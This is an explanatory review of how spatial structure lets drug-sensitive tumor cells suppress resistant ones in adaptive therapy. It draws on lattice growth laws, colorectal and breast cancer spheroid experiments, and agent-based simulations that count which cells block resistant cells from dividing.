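# Spatial structure and the suppression of resistant tumor cells

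## How drug-sensitive cells can hold back resistant ones

A tumor contains a mix of cells, and a drug rarely kills all of them. A *sensitive cell* is a tumor cell that the drug kills or stops from growing; a *resistant cell* keeps growing under the drug. The two kinds compete for the same space, oxygen and nutrients, so each can slow the other's growth. Most cancer treatment makes no use of this competition. In *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment*, a review of mathematical models, Belkhir, Thomas and Roche (2021) trace the alternative to Robert Gatenby and colleagues, who proposed deliberately leaving a substantial number of sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones.

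The usual approach, *continuous therapy*, gives the maximum tolerated dose without planned breaks, in the hope of killing every tumor cell. That aim is sound when a cure is likely, but advanced tumors often contain resistant cells before treatment starts, and the drug then removes only their competitors. Suppose a patch of tissue has room for 10,000 cells and is full, with 9,990 sensitive cells and 10 resistant ones. The resistant cells have almost no room to multiply. If the drug kills the sensitive cells, the resistant ones can fill the patch in about ten doublings. This faster growth of resistant cells after treatment removes their sensitive competitors is called *competitive release*. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, describe it as a way aggressive treatment may speed up the resistance that makes it fail.

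In *adaptive therapy*, doctors lower the dose or pause the drug according to the tumor's response. In one prostate cancer trial, they gave the drug until the tumor had shrunk to half its starting size, withheld it until the tumor had grown back, and then repeated the cycle. During each pause, sensitive cells recover and again compete with resistant ones. The drug does nothing to resistant cells, so, as *Deriving Optimal Treatment Timing for Adaptive Therapy* points out, a doctor can limit them only indirectly, through the sensitive cells. The drawback is that the patient keeps a tumor. Researchers usually compare treatments by *time to progression*, the time from the start of treatment until the tumor passes a set size, often 20 percent above its starting size.

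### What makes the competition strong or weak

Resistance can slow a cell's growth. Resistant cells may use energy to pump the drug out, repair DNA or run an altered metabolism, and *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes this as leaving less for dividing. The *fitness cost of resistance* is the amount by which resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones when no drug is present. If sensitive cells double every 20 hours and resistant cells every 25, the cost is 20 percent of the growth rate, and after 100 hours a population that began half and half has two sensitive cells for every resistant one. But the resistant cells have still multiplied sixteenfold. A fitness cost changes the proportions, but one kind of cell grows at the other's expense only when something they need is in short supply. Doctors also can't count on resistance having a cost. *Spatial structure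 impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* (Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which resistant cells had no fitness cost, and one in which they outgrew the sensitive cells.

The shortage worsens as the population approaches the *carrying capacity*, the largest number of cells that the available space and resources can support, which is 10,000 in the patch above. A few resistant cells added to 1,000 sensitive ones would face little competition, but the same few added to 9,900 would have very little room to multiply.

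Cell death also magnifies any suppression of growth. *Turnover* is the rate at which cells die without treatment, relative to the rate at which they divide. Strobl and colleagues use 30 percent, their earlier estimate for prostate cancer. At that rate, a population with plenty of room loses 30 cells for every 100 divisions, for a net gain of 70. If crowding halves the divisions, 30 cells still die and the net gain is only 20. Growth therefore falls by more than two thirds, whereas without deaths it would fall by half. In packed tissue, however, every death also opens a space that a resistant neighbor may take.

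### Mixed and packed populations

In a *well-mixed model*, every cell competes equally with every other, so position does not matter. This roughly describes cells in a stirred flask, but not most cells in a solid tumor, where a daughter cell stays near its mother and the descendants of one resistant cell form a connected cluster called a *nest*.

Kimmel, Marzban and colleagues (2026), in *Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition*, start from a single rule, that a cell can divide only if at least one neighboring site is empty. If cells move far enough between divisions to be scattered at random, the chance that a cell has no free neighbor is roughly the fraction of sites that are filled, raised to the power of the number of neighbors. For 10,000 cells placed at random on a grid of 20,000 sites, with four neighbors to a site, that chance is one half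 to the fourth power, or 1 in 16, so about 9,400 of the cells can divide.

When cells are packed together, only those on the edge have a free site beside them, and the enclosed cells cannot divide. A block of 10 by 10 cells with empty ground around it has 36 edge cells and 64 enclosed ones. In a block of 100 by 100, only 396 of the 10,000 cells are on the edge, so under 4 percent have room to divide, compared with 94 percent of the same number of scattered cells. A block with sides of *m* cells has 4*m* − 4 edge cells, so the edge grows with the square root of the population, while the number of enclosed cells grows almost as fast as the population.

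A mixed population can still suppress resistant cells severely if it is close enough to its carrying capacity. On a grid that is 99 percent full, by the same formula, only about 4 percent of the scattered cells have a free site next to them, as few as in the large block. Suppression in a mixed population depends on how full the whole grid is, whereas in a packed population it depends on what lies next to each cell.

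### Why a packed nest grows slowly

The edge count leads to a growth law. Take a round nest of radius *R* in which only the cells within depth *w* of the edge divide, at rate *r*. When *R* is much larger than *w*, the dividing rim has an area of about 2π*Rw*, and the nest's area *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *r* × 2π*Rw*.

Since *A* = π*R*², the same quantity also equals 2π*R* × d*R*/d*t*. Setting the two equal and canceling 2π*R* leaves

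d*R*/d*t* = *rw*.

The radius grows at a constant speed, from *R*₀ to *R*₀ + *rwt* after time *t*. The number of cells is proportional to the area, so it rises with the square of time, whereas a population in which every cell divides would grow exponentially.

If unhindered cells double once a day (*r* = 0.69 per day), the rim is five cells deep, and the nest starts with a radius of 50 cells, its edge advances by about three and a half cell widths a day. In ten days the nest grows from about 7,900 cells to about 22,000, whereas ten unhindered doublings would have produced eight million.

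Kimmel and colleagues reach the same law from their lattice. Without cell death or movement, their equation for the cell number *n* is d*n*/d*t* = 2*r*√*n*, so √*n* rises linearly with time. They count about 2√*n* surface cells, whereas a square block has 4√*n* − 4. This difference changes how fast the nest grows, but *n* still grows with the square of time. In three dimensions, a constant speed at the edge makes volume grow with the cube of time. *Explaining in-vitro to in-vivo efficacy correlations in oncology pre-clinical development* recounts how Mayneord fitted such a model to rat sarcomas in 1932.

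Very small nests don't follow the law, because every cell can divide in a nest no wider than the rim. These nests grow exponentially, but this phase can be short. In the simulations in *Control of cell colony growth by contact inhibition* (2018), colonies of cells that stick to each other stopped growing exponentially when they had only tens of cells.

A resistant nest with no other cells around it grows slowly because its own cells block one another. Sensitive neighbors can slow it further only at its edge. If they fill every site around the 10 by 10 block, its 36 edge cells, like the 64 behind them, have no free site to divide into, and growth stops. This is *confinement*, in which the resistant clone cannot expand because surrounding cells take the space or nutrients it needs. When a drug clears away the sensitive cells, the 36 edge cells can divide again, but the other 64 remain blocked.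 Slow growth is therefore weak evidence for confinement unless someone has also measured how fast the same nest grows with nothing around it.

### Lack of room and lack of food

The derivation does not specify why the inner cells stop dividing. One possible reason is *physical blocking*, in which a cell has no free site next to it, as when it is wedged between others on a dish with plenty of nutrients. Another is *resource depletion*, in which cells nearer the edge use up nutrients or oxygen before these reach the interior. This can happen in *spheroids*, small balls of cultured tumor cells with gradients of oxygen and nutrients. A cell at the center of a large spheroid may have room to divide but no oxygen. Real tumors can combine both mechanisms.

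Either nutrient depletion or mechanical pressure can confine cell division to a rim. In the simulated bacterial colonies of *Mechanical interactions in bacterial colonies and the surfing probability of beneficial mutations* (2017), cells in the center consume the nutrient faster than diffusion replaces it. Growth becomes limited to a narrow layer at the edge, and the colony's radius then increases roughly linearly with time. Álvarez-Murphy, Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Active Growth Layer Induced by Micromechanical Feedback Shapes Proliferating Cell Collectives*, left nutrients out of their model. Their cells are soft discs that push on their neighbors and grow more slowly the more their neighbors squeeze them. Pressure builds up in the middle until growth there stops, leaving an active layer around the outside. In their equations, the speed of the front equals the free growth rate multiplied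 by the depth of that layer, which is again *rw*.

The two mechanisms are therefore hard to tell apart from growth alone. Álvarez-Murphy and colleagues show that, as long as the front stays smooth, the pressure model and the standard nutrient model are "dynamically indistinguishable". Even the division rate and the depth of the dividing rim are hard to separate. *Efficient Radial-Shell Model for 3D Tumor Spheroid Dynamics with Radiotherapy* finds that once a spheroid's radius exceeds about three rim-widths, its growth curve determines only the product of rate and depth, so a thin rim of fast-dividing cells looks the same as a thick rim of slow ones. Adding nutrient should be a better test of the mechanism, because it should deepen the rim if lack of nutrient sets the depth, but not in the pressure model, where the depth depends on the cells' size, their drag against the surface and their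 internal viscosity.

Which sensitive cells are useful during treatment depends on how they suppress the resistant ones. If they physically block a resistant nest, only the cells touching it hold it in, and a single death at the border gives a resistant cell space to grow into. If they deplete resources, more distant sensitive cells can also starve the nest, provided they lie between it and the supply. The nest's depth in the tumor then matters more than whether sensitive cells surround it, and killing the tumor's outer layers would let more resources reach the resistant cells inside even if their immediate neighbors survived.

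### Counting what a scan cannot show

Very little of this competition can be observed in a patient. Wu and colleagues note that imaging measures tumor size only coarsely and does not show which clones the tumor contains. Biopsies are too invasive to repeat often. Even a good result for adaptive therapy would not prove that competition produced it, because a gentler drug schedule may also affect the immune system and the blood vessels, as Belkhir and colleagues point out.

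Much of the evidence on position therefore comes from *agent-based models*, which simulate each cell individually and, in this case, track its position. At every step, each cell may die or attempt to divide. The daughter cell goes into a free neighboring site, and if there is none, the division fails. The drug kills some of the sensitive cells. The modeler can record every failed division and the types of cells around it, and can run the same starting tumor once under each treatment, with no immune system to confuse the comparison.

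Such a count is exact for the simulation, but it depends on rules that the modeler chose. *A seven‐step guide to spatial, agent‐based modelling of tumour evolution* (Colyer, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which an enclosed cell may divide by pushing others toward the nearest gap. If the pushing has no limit, the 64 cells inside the small block can all divide, and the square-of-time law no longer holds. Experiments are needed to determine whether living tumor cells push like this, and how far.

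Together, these mechanisms suggest that sensitive cells contain resistant ones mainly where they surround them. The fairest test would hold the drug and the numbers of both cell types fixed and vary only their arrangement. It would count against the claim if sensitive cells suppressed resistant ones just as strongly in a stirred flask, where no cell keeps its neighbors. It would also count against the claim if nests of resistant cells grew no faster in open space than inside a ring of sensitive cells, since crowding within the nest would then explain the slow growth, or if surrounded nests expanded anyway by pushing or crawling. Finally, adaptive therapy might gain as much time over continuous therapy when the resistant cells lie on the tumor's open edge as when they lie deep inside it. That benefit would then need another explanation, such as the blood supply or the immune response.

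## Cancer cells in flat culture and in spheroids

In *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, Bacevic, Noble and colleagues (2017) treated the same mixture of tumor cells on flat dishes and in spheroids, with 1 resistant cell for every 99 sensitive ones. A low drug dose held back the resistant cells in the spheroids but not on the dishes. Blood vessels or immune cells might explain a good result in a patient, but neither setting has them, so the comparison comes closer to isolating competition than a clinical trial can. However, the dishes and spheroids differed in more than how the cells were arranged.

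### A resistant line that grows almost as fast

The drug, NU6102, inhibits CDK1 and CDK2, two enzymes that drive a cell through its division cycle. At 20 µM (micromoles per liter) it stopped growth in every cell line that Bacevic and colleagues tried, and at 50 µM it killed large numbers of cells. They chose HCT-116, a human colorectal cancer line that evolves resistance to such drugs quickly, and grew it in 50 µM from the start. Every three days they moved a tenth of the cells into fresh medium containing the drug. The resistant line that emerged, R50, grew poorly in the drug at first, but after repeated rounds 50 µM no longer slowed it. After two or six months without NU6102, the cells still grew just as well when they were exposed to it again.

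R50 cells divide more slowly than the ordinary HCT-116 cells they came from. Their CDK2 gene has no mutations, but the CDK2 enzyme is less active, and the cells depend on large amounts of a related enzyme, CDK6. At any moment, 20 percent fewer R50 cells are copying their DNA, though they die no more often. Their *relative fitness*, the growth rate of the resistant cells divided by that of the sensitive ones, was 90 to 95 percent without the drug. At 90 percent, R50 cells double nine times while sensitive cells double ten times, so a mixture that starts even would then have two sensitive cells for every resistant one.

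On a flat dish, this difference in growth rate explains nearly all of the change in a mixture's composition. If two kinds of cell grow exponentially without affecting each other, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a constant rate, equal to the difference between their growth rates when each grows alone. Bacevic and colleagues grew mixtures without the drug for a month, starting with 1, 10 or 50 percent R50 cells. The ratio shifted at about that rate, so the sensitive cells were outgrowing the resistant ones without measurably slowing them.

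The 90 to 95 percent figure is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. The green fluorescent label that marked the sensitive cells slowed their growth, so the researchers gave the R50 cells a red label to offset this. R50 cells that had spent months away from the drug also declined relative to the sensitive cells faster than their separate growth rates predicted, which the paper attributes to a kind of addiction to the drug.

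### A low dose on flat dishes

For the treatment test, the researchers put 200,000 cells on each dish, 1 percent of them R50, and followed the mixtures for 18 days. Some dishes received 50 µM continuously and others for one day in every three. The rest received a version of adaptive therapy in which the dose began at 15 µM, just under the amount needed to hold the population steady. Every three days, the researchers raised or lowered this dose by 20 percent to keep the cells covering 70 to 80 percent of the dish.

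At 50 µM the sensitive cells died out and the R50 cells grew freely. The adjusted low dose stopped the sensitive cells from dividing without killing them, as intended, and they swelled as aging cells do. It had almost no effect on the R50 cells, and other low doses also failed to suppress them.

### How much time a growth difference can buy

A mathematical model had led Bacevic and colleagues to expect this failure. An earlier model had made the relative fitness of resistant cells proportional to their share of the tumor, so that cells making up 1 percent of the tumor grow at 1 percent of their full rate. The rarer the resistant cells are in that model, the longer adaptive therapy can control them, with no upper limit. Bacevic and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because a cell competes mainly with the cells near it. In their model, resistant cells have a constant relative fitness *f*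 while they are rare and surrounded by sensitive cells, and they grow at their full rate once they are abundant enough to escape.

The relative benefit of adaptive therapy is its time to progression divided by the time under continuous therapy. Progression here means that the tumor has regained its starting size. For realistic values, the greatest possible benefit is about

1/*f* − (*λ*/*μ*)(1/*f* − 1),

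where *λ* is the rate at which sensitive cells divide without treatment and *μ* is the rate at which they die at the maximum tolerated dose.

A simplified tumor gives the same expression. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the total number of cells at the start divided by the number of resistant ones. Adaptive therapy keeps the tumor at its starting size until resistant cells, growing at rate *fλ*, have filled it, which takes a time *L*/(*fλ*). Under continuous therapy the sensitive cells decline at rate *μ* − *λ*. The resistant cells grow at *fλ* until they outnumber the sensitive ones and at *λ* from then on, and together these two stretches last

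*Lμ* / (*λ*[*μ* − *λ*(1 − *f*)]).

Dividing the adaptive time by the continuous time gives the formula. *L* cancels, so the ceiling is the same whether one cell in a hundred or one in a million is resistant.

If the drug kills sensitive cells twice as fast as they divide, *λ*/*μ* is 0.5. The formula then gives 1.11 − 0.5 × 0.11, or about 1.06, when *f* is 0.9, and 4 − 0.5 × 3, or 2.5, when *f* is 0.25. For a tumor that doubles every ten days and starts with 1 percent resistant cells, the simplified version predicts progression at 74 days under adaptive therapy and 70 under continuous therapy when *f* is 0.9, and at 266 and 106 days when *f* is 0.25. Bacevic and colleagues conclude that adaptive therapy offers little benefit unless sensitive cells grow at least twice as fast as rare resistant ones.

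R50 cells on a dish are far from that threshold. But *f*, the growth of resistant cells while sensitive cells surround them, depends on the surroundings as well as on the cell. The same line could therefore have an *f* of 0.9 on a dish and a much lower one inside a spheroid.

### The same mixture in spheroids

To make spheroids, the researchers put 1,500 cells, about 15 of them R50, into wells coated with agarose, a gel that cells do not stick to. After four days the cells had formed a ball about 0.35 mm across. They then added the drug and replaced half the medium every three days until day 28. The researchers could not wash the drug out without breaking or losing the spheroids, so each spheroid stayed at one dose.

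At 50 µM, the spheroids stopped growing at first but then grew back quickly, and at day 28 they consisted entirely of R50 cells. The drug slowed growth slightly at 10 µM and strongly at 20 µM, and at both doses the spheroids consisted overwhelmingly of sensitive cells at day 28. The 20 µM dose therefore controlled both spheroid size and resistant cells better than 50 µM did.

Spheroids grown without any drug had no detectable R50 cells at the end. A 10 percent growth disadvantage does not easily explain this. At that disadvantage, the sensitive cells would have to double 33 times to reduce the R50 share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. That is one doubling every 20 hours for the whole 28 days, but spheroids grow more slowly as they get larger. Something about the spheroid probably increased the disadvantage.

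The result at 20 µM is even harder to explain by growth rates, because on flat dishes this dose stops sensitive cells from growing, while R50 cells tolerate far more. Sensitive cells that barely divide can't outgrow R50 cells, but they can still take up space and use oxygen.

### Removing the model's rules one at a time

The spheroid measurements covered volume and composition. To study position, Bacevic and colleagues built an agent-based model of a slice through a spheroid, with cells on a square grid. Oxygen and drug diffuse in from the surrounding medium, and their local concentrations determine each cell's chances of dividing and dying. Cells with too little oxygen die and form a dead core. A living cell can divide only if it has enough room nearby. Resistant cells divide at 90 percent of the rate of sensitive cells.

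Each simulated spheroid began with 1 percent resistant cells scattered at random, grew from 0.07 to 0.3 mm³, and was then exposed to the drug for 24 days. Across 1,000 runs at 20 µM, the median spheroid grew by 38 percent and the median share of resistant cells at the end was 0.8 percent. At 50 µM, the median growth was 930 percent and the median resistant share was 100 percent. If resistant cells still made up about 1 percent when treatment began, their number rose by roughly a tenth at the lower dose and a thousandfold at the higher one. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different measurements.

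In some runs at 20 µM, resistance exceeded 10 percent at day 28. Bacevic and colleagues plotted how often this happened against the starting distance between the outermost resistant cell and the edge of the spheroid. That distance ranged only from zero to about three cell diameters, yet resistance was much more likely to exceed 10 percent when the cell started close to the edge, where cells have both space and oxygen.

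Removing the fitness cost, so that both kinds of cell divided equally fast without the drug, mattered much less than the starting position of the resistant cells. This follows from the crowding rule, because a cell that cannot divide loses nothing by dividing slowly. Crowding also hides growth differences in yeast colonies. The result complicates the paper's summary, which says that spatial structure "amplifies the fitness penalty" of resistant cells, because most of the containment in the simulation remained without any penalty.

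Removing the growth period before treatment made a large difference, even though the drug dose, fitness cost and crowding rule were unchanged. The median spheroid then grew by 950 percent at 20 µM, about as much as the standard model did at 50 µM, and the final resistant share was 74 percent. The growth period normally buries resistant cells. As the spheroid expands from 0.07 to 0.3 mm³, its radius increases by about 0.16 mm, and most of the new outer tissue descends from sensitive cells, which initially make up 99 percent of the population. Without that period, some of the randomly placed resistant cells are still at the surface when treatment begins.

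The last change let cells divide however crowded they were, at rates that still depended on oxygen and drug. Containment failed completely. Spheroids grew faster at 20 µM than at 50 µM, and resistance typically reached 100 percent. In this model, competition for oxygen was not enough to contain the resistant cells, and physical blocking was necessary. Living cells that push their neighbors aside would fall somewhere between the two versions, depending on how far they can push. Bacevic and colleagues did not report whether sensitive cells or a resistant cell's own relatives blocked it, but a later lattice model provides that count.

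### What else changed between dish and spheroid

The researchers had to leave 20 to 30 percent of each flat culture dish uncovered so they could keep measuring growth and adjusting the dose, and they acknowledge that competition for space was therefore minimal. If cells are scattered randomly and each has four neighboring sites, the chance that a cell on a dish that is 75 percent full has no free site beside it is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, so about two thirds of the cells can divide.

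Sensitive cells may therefore have failed to contain R50 on the dishes because of low density, flat geometry, or both. Growing the flat layer until it covered the dish would help separate these causes. If sensitive cells under a low dose held R50 back there, containment would need a full population but not a three-dimensional one. If R50 still grew freely, the depth of the spheroid, with its shortage of oxygen, would seem more important.

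The treatments also differed, because the low dose changed with the cells' response on the dishes but stayed constant in the spheroids. The successful half of the experiment, in spheroids, therefore compared a low dose with a high one and did not test adaptive therapy in the full sense. In earlier mouse experiments, animals on the adaptive schedule received more drug in total than those on the standard schedule, which might have explained the better control. The spheroid experiment settled this doubt, because the spheroids at 20 µM received less drug than those at 50 µM.

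The drug also has to diffuse into a spheroid, so its concentration inside differs from that in the medium. Sensitive cells near the center may have survived partly because less drug reached them. In flat culture every cell is exposed to the medium, so the dose the cells receive is much closer to the nominal dose.

A more serious complication is that R50 cells tolerate low oxygen poorly. They did markedly worse than the parent line in 1 percent oxygen (ordinary culture has 21 percent), and they also suffered more when the researchers cut the serum that supplies growth factors. The inside of a spheroid is short of oxygen and nutrients, so sensitive cells may have suppressed R50 partly by using up oxygen that R50 needed more than they did. The simulation produced containment without this weakness, so the weakness need not be essential, but nobody knows how much it contributed in the real spheroids.

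Some evidence suggests that such costs grow under poor conditions. When Bacevic and colleagues injected each line separately into mice, R50 tumors grew markedly more slowly than tumors of the parent line, a wider gap than 90 to 95 percent would suggest. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* reports that in untreated mice with mixed tumors of sensitive and resistant ovarian cancer cells, the resistant share had fallen in every tumor after 12 weeks. These tumors, like the spheroids, combine crowding with scarcity, so they can't show which of the two was responsible.

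All of the treatment results come from one cell line and one drug, NU6102. The drug does not behave well enough in the body for testing in mice, so the same experiment cannot be repeated in a living animal.

### Breast cancer spheroids with more resistant cells

Another set of spheroid experiments shows how much the outcome depends on the cells used and the proportion that are resistant. In *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance*, Emond, West and colleagues (2026) used two estrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer cell lines, MCF-7 and T-47D. They made resistant versions by exposing cells to paclitaxel or doxorubicin, two chemotherapy drugs, for 24 hours a week over six to eight months. They then seeded spheroids of 5,000 cells with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent resistant cells and followed them for 18 to 25 days.

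Their analysis assumes that each cell type's growth rate changes linearly with the mix of cells. If *s* is the fraction of cells that are sensitive, sensitive cells grow at rate *As* + *B*(1 − *s*) and resistant cells at *Cs* + *D*(1 − *s*). Resistant cells increase their share when almost all cells are sensitive if *C* is greater than *A*, and sensitive cells increase theirs when almost all cells are resistant if *B* is greater than *D*.

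In the MCF-7 spheroids, sensitive cells had the advantage under every treatment, even chemotherapy. The drug slowed them more than it slowed the resistant cells, but not enough to cancel their faster growth. In T-47D spheroids, sensitive cells had the advantage without treatment, but resistant cells had it under paclitaxel. Sensitive cells therefore do not always suppress resistant ones in spheroids.

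These results are compatible with those from the colorectal line because the mixtures were so different. If cells occupy a cubic grid at random, with six neighbors each, a resistant cell has only sensitive neighbors 94 percent of the time in a 1 percent mixture, but 18 percent of the time in a 25 percent mixture. Most resistant cells in the breast cancer spheroids therefore began next to other resistant cells, and their clusters were much more likely to reach the surface. Emond and colleagues did not analyze the cells' positions or grow the same mixtures on flat dishes for comparison.

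Their method would also have had trouble detecting confinement. The value of *C*, which describes resistant cells when they are rare, comes from extending a line below 25 percent, the lowest share of resistant cells they tested in a mixed culture. If growth drops sharply when sensitive cells enclose a small nest of resistant cells, as Bacevic and colleagues assume, a straight line through the higher shares will miss the drop. Emond and colleagues also fitted exponential growth to each population, but a confined nest may stop growing or grow only at its edge.

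The treatment that worked best in these spheroids attacked both sensitive and resistant cells. Disulfiram, a drug used to treat alcoholism, slowed the resistant cells more, while chemotherapy slowed the sensitive cells more. Overall growth was lowest when both drugs were given continuously, with disulfiram at its highest dose. The combination also worked better than alternating between the two drugs. When a second drug can attack resistant cells directly, doctors have less reason to keep sensitive cells alive as a barrier.

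### When neighbors stop competing, or help

In an experiment described in Technology Networks' *Importance of cellular interactions for treatment resistant cancer cells revealed*, researchers treated lung cancer cells with the drug gefitinib for six months, then grew the resistant descendants together with their sensitive ancestors. The ancestors displaced the resistant cells when there was no gefitinib, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Evolutionary games have high stakes in treatment resistant cancer*, but the resistant cells displaced the ancestors when the drug was present.

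Sensitive cells benefit from faster growth only while they can grow, so a drug that stops their growth removes that advantage. In the colorectal spheroids, however, sensitive cells remained dominant at 20 µM, a dose that nearly halted the spheroid's growth. If physical blocking is the reason, the suppression can continue during treatment, as long as the drug leaves enough sensitive cells in place. A pause in treatment would then serve mainly to replace the sensitive cells that had died.

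Cells can also help one another. In Emond and colleagues' equations, resistant cells help sensitive ones whenever *B* is greater than *A*. Griffiths and Emond, in a summary on *The Mathematical Oncology Blog*, describe resistant breast cancer cells that produce extra estradiol, a hormone that promotes growth. The estradiol spreads to nearby sensitive cells and lets them multiply under treatment, so sensitive cells grow better beside resistant ones than alone. This help could even preserve the ring of sensitive cells around a resistant nest, but the tumor as a whole would grow faster. In their experiments, blocking this help controlled both kinds of cell.

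## A lattice model that counts which cells block resistant cells

Bacevic and colleagues found that resistant cells stayed suppressed in their simulated spheroids only if crowding could stop a cell from dividing, but they did not record which cells did the crowding. Strobl and colleagues built a simpler agent-based model and counted the cells that blocked resistant ones. Their model has no oxygen, nutrients, blood vessels or immune cells, so a sensitive cell can hold back a resistant one only by physically blocking it. Sensitive cells did block resistant cells in the simulations, but most of a typical resistant cell's neighbors were also resistant.

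### The rules

The tumor is a flat grid of 100 by 100 sites, each of which is either empty or holds one cell. A cell has four neighboring sites, to its north, south, east and west. In the basic version the cells start at random positions, and the simulation then advances one day at a time by these rules:

1. Each cell attempts to divide at a rate of 0.027 per day, or about once every 37 days. Resistant cells attempt it less often if resistance has a fitness cost.
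2. If all four neighboring sites are full, the attempt fails and the cell stays as it is.
3. If at least one site is free, a daughter cell appears in a free site chosen at random.
4. While the drug is on, a sensitive cell that attempts to divide and has a free site dies with probability 0.75. Otherwise it divides as usual.
5. In runs with turnover, any cell may also die at a fixed rate, whatever surrounds it. Its site is free at once.

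Cells never move or push each other, and the drug is equally strong everywhere.

Under the fourth rule, the drug kills only sensitive cells that have room to divide. It can't kill a sensitive cell in the middle of a dense cluster, so it shrinks the cluster from the edge inward. Out of every 100 attempts to divide by sensitive cells with room, 75 end in a death and 25 in a birth. This is a net loss of 50 cells, so sensitive cells with open space around them decline half as fast as they would grow without the drug.

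Adaptive therapy follows the rule from the prostate cancer trial. The drug stops when the tumor shrinks to half its starting number of cells and resumes when it regrows to the full number. The tumor has progressed once it is 20 percent above its starting size. During an early pause, sensitive cells sometimes regrew enough to push a tumor briefly past this limit before the drug shrank it again, so Strobl and colleagues ignored any crossing in the first 150 days. They ran every starting tumor once under each treatment, with the same sequence of random numbers, and repeated the comparison with at least 250 tumors.

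### One resistant cell through a treatment cycle

In the basic test, cells fill 75 percent of the grid and 0.1 percent of them are resistant, which makes 7,500 cells, seven or eight of them resistant. A resistant cell that starts with sensitive cells on all four sides cannot divide. Once the drug is applied, a sensitive neighbor with a free site on its far side dies when it tries to divide. This makes room for the resistant cell, and its next attempt to divide succeeds. The resulting pair has six sites around it, and each further death among the sensitive cells there gives it another chance to divide.

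Treatment stops when the tumor shrinks to 3,750 cells. Sensitive cells beside gaps can then divide without dying, and some of their daughters land next to the two resistant cells, whose attempts to divide begin to fail again. When the tumor grows back to 7,500 cells, treatment resumes and reopens some of those sites. If every sensitive cell had room to divide, the decline would take about 51 days and the regrowth about 26, but crowding slows both. Under continuous therapy, the sensitive cells don't regrow, and the gaps stay open until resistant cells fill them.

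After several cycles, the original resistant cell may have its own descendants on all four sides. Without turnover, these descendants never die, so the original cell never divides again, whatever happens to the sensitive cells.

Adaptive therapy delayed progression by an average of 15.3 months compared with continuous therapy (95 percent confidence interval 14.8 to 15.9), although resistance had no fitness cost and only the drug killed cells. With unlimited room, seven or eight cells would grow to 9,000, the number at which this tumor has progressed, in about nine months. The share of resistant cells' attempts to divide that failed rose sharply whenever treatment paused, and it stayed above the level under continuous therapy until late in the treatment. Since the two runs in each pair differ only in the drug schedule, the pauses must have helped by blocking divisions. The rates come from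 prostate cancer, but Strobl and colleagues intend the results as a comparison of the treatments, not as forecasts in months for patients.

### Fuller tumors and rarer resistance

When cells filled only 25 percent of the grid, the tumor went through almost as many cycles, but each pause slowed the resistant cells much less. The sensitive cells survived the treatment but were too spread out to block the resistant cells. At 25 percent density, a randomly placed cell has all four sides occupied 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent at 75 percent density.

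A larger share of resistant cells can also limit adaptive therapy by preventing pauses in treatment. With 1 percent resistant cells at 75 percent density, adaptive therapy completed a single cycle and gained 2.5 months. The drug must shrink the whole tumor to 3,750 cells before it can be stopped, but it cannot remove resistant cells. Once there are more than 3,750 of them, treatment becomes continuous. When Strobl and colleagues instead stopped the drug after a 30 percent reduction, the gain rose to 6.5 months. This rule stops the drug at 5,250 cells, which leaves more sensitive cells in place and still allows a pause when there are four or five thousand resistant cells.

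*Deriving Optimal Treatment Timing for Adaptive Therapy*, a later paper by the same group, uses well-mixed models and replaces the two limits with a single threshold, above which the patient receives the drug. This delays progression longer than the 50 percent rule does, and higher thresholds delay it more. But the simulation measures the tumor every day, and doctors measure it less often. In one example, the 50 percent rule controlled a tumor when checkups were 26 days apart, but when they were 29 days apart, the tumor progressed in the first cycle because sensitive cells grew past the limit between visits. A doctor who keeps the tumor large to maintain competition has less time to notice that it is growing.

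### Fitness costs, and deaths that open gaps

A fitness cost made resistant nests smaller and delayed progression under both treatments. It increased the advantage of adaptive therapy only modestly, and only when resistant cells were rare. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* suggests that spatial structure may raise the cost of resistance by trapping resistant cells far from the growing edge. In the lattice model this happens even if the built-in cost is zero, so a researcher who measured only the growth of the whole resistant population could attribute slow growth to the cells themselves when their position caused it.

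Turnover had a larger effect. When cells died at 30 percent of the rate at which they tried to divide, tumors went through more cycles and adaptive therapy had a greater benefit. But fewer of the resistant cells' attempts to divide failed, because deaths opened gaps inside the nests as well as around them.

The benefit persists despite the gaps because deaths lower net growth, so each blocked division removes a larger share of it. Suppose that 70 of every 100 division attempts fail without turnover, for a net growth of 30 cells. With turnover, the gaps reduce failures to 55 but 30 cells die, for a net growth of 15. If a treatment pause then causes ten more failures in each case, net growth falls by a third without turnover, from 30 to 20, and by two thirds with it, from 15 to 5.

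A tumor with high turnover may respond well to adaptive therapy partly because it grows slowly. Strobl and colleagues kept the division rate the same when they added deaths, which lengthens the doubling time of an unhindered population from 26 days to 37. The simulations in *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* instead gave each cell type the same doubling time at low and high turnover, and turnover made little difference to all but one of the protocols. Those protocols used several drugs, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

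### Who the neighbors are

As treatment went on, resistant cells' attempts to divide failed more and more often, even under continuous therapy. That therapy was removing the sensitive cells, so something else had to be blocking the resistant ones. Strobl and colleagues recorded what occupied the four sites around each resistant cell and found that, under either treatment, the most common occupant was another resistant cell. Only a small proportion of resistant cells competed with sensitive ones. As a nest of resistant cells grows, most of its cells end up in the core, where related cells block them from dividing.

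This finding weakens the usual explanation of adaptive therapy, that sensitive cells suppress resistant ones, but by less than the count suggests. In a 10 by 10 block of resistant cells, each cell has four neighboring sites, which makes 400 in total, and only 40 of these are outside the block. Even if sensitive cells fill all 40, 90% of the neighbors are resistant. But without those 40 sensitive cells, the 36 resistant cells on the block's edge could divide.

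Counting the neighbors that block resistant cells therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing those neighbors. Resistant cells block each other behind the edge of a nest, so large nests grow slowly even when nothing surrounds them. Sensitive cells determine whether the edge can advance, so adaptive therapy can stop the remaining growth with a small number of well-placed sensitive cells, such as 200 for a nest of 50 by 50 cells.

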